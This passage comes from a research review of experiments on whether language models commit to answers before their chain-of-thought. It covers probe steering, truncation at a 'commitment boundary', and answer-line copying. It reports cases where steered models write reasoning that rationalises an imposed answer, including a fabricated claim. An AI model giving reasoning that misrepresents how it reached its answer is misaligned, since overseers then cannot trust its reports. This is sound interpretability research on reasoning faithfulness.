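Cox and colleagues tested this by adding their probe's direction to the hidden state at every token the model wrote. This changed the final answer more often than adding a random perpendicular direction of the same size. Sometimes the reasoning changed to support the new answer. In one example, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that followed from it. In other cases the reasoning stayed correct and the answer contradicted it. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed tool-calling decisions in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and found that the reasoning often justified the new decision.

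These experiments show that the direction affects the output. They don't show that a decision made before the reasoning controls the output, because Cox and colleagues also shifted the tokens where the model writes its answer. As with the progress vector, part of steering's effect may come from making certain words more likely. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the shift before the answer begins. Steering also had little effect in the one reasoning model they tried.

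*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removed the direction for the answer token from the hidden states and found that correctness changed in up to 23% of cases for one 7-billion-parameter model and up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter one. But a model needs that direction to write its answer, no matter when it settled on one. Removing the direction only from early tokens would be a better test of commitment.

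Cox and colleagues also tested whether a model that has an early answer is committed to it. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they instead used reasoning containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, every model changed more than half of its answers on the anachronism task, where the early probes were nearly perfect. The early answer on that task seems to be a default that the model keeps unless the reasoning contradicts it.

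Han and colleagues replaced the model's state just before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The information the probe decodes before a name strongly affects the next few tokens but, in this task, apparently not the final answer.

### Damaging the reasoning

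Cutting a trace short and making the model answer shows more directly when the answer stops changing. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence. They call the sentence that raises the model's confidence most the commitment boundary. In mathematics traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the change was abrupt. The boundary came 43% to 68% of the way through this model's traces, depending on the task, and 13% to 23% of the way through a Gemma model's. Scalena and colleagues left out questions that the models could answer correctly without reasoning, which are the clearest candidates for commitment before the trace.

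The researchers also trained probes to detect when the model had reached its final answer. Position matters much more for this label, because nearly all traces are unsettled at the start and settled at the end. They compared the probe with a rule that stops every trace at the same fraction of its length. This is a strong position-only baseline because it uses the trace's final length, which isn't known in advance. Stopping at the probe's signal preserved more accuracy when both methods cut the same amount of reasoning. The probe therefore used information specific to each trace, though it could still have been detecting that the answer had appeared in the text.

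To test whether later sentences affect the answer, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers either before or after the boundary. When they changed 20% of the numbers, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs if the changes came before the boundary and in 95% if they came after. They conclude that the reasoning after the boundary has little effect on the answer.

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a flaw in many experiments of this kind. Garcia gave models finished solutions to school mathematics problems, with some steps damaged, and asked for the answer. Damage to the last third cut Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy from 97% to 21%, while damage to the first third had no effect. But the last third included a final line stating the answer, such as "The answer is 24". Once Garcia removed that line, damage to the last third lowered accuracy by only four percentage points.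 In a second experiment, Garcia varied the reasoning and the answer line separately.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Accuracy, Qwen 2.5 3B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

The models mostly copied the stated answer. Copying the last line makes a model sensitive to late damage and insensitive to early damage, so the first is weaker evidence that a model is still working out its answer, and the second is weaker evidence that the early reasoning is decorative. Larger models copied less. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave the wrong answer 30% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 1% of the time. These results are for models reading a finished solution. While the models were writing their own,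 Garcia's probes found early commitment in under 5% of cases.

The same problem could affect the damage test at the commitment boundary. If the boundary is often the sentence where the model first writes its answer, changing numbers before it sometimes changes the written answer, while damage after it leaves a correct copy in place. When the damage came before the boundary, the model also had no later text to help it recover. Repeating the test with every written copy of the answer removed from both parts would show how much of the difference between 61% and 95% comes from the reasoning.
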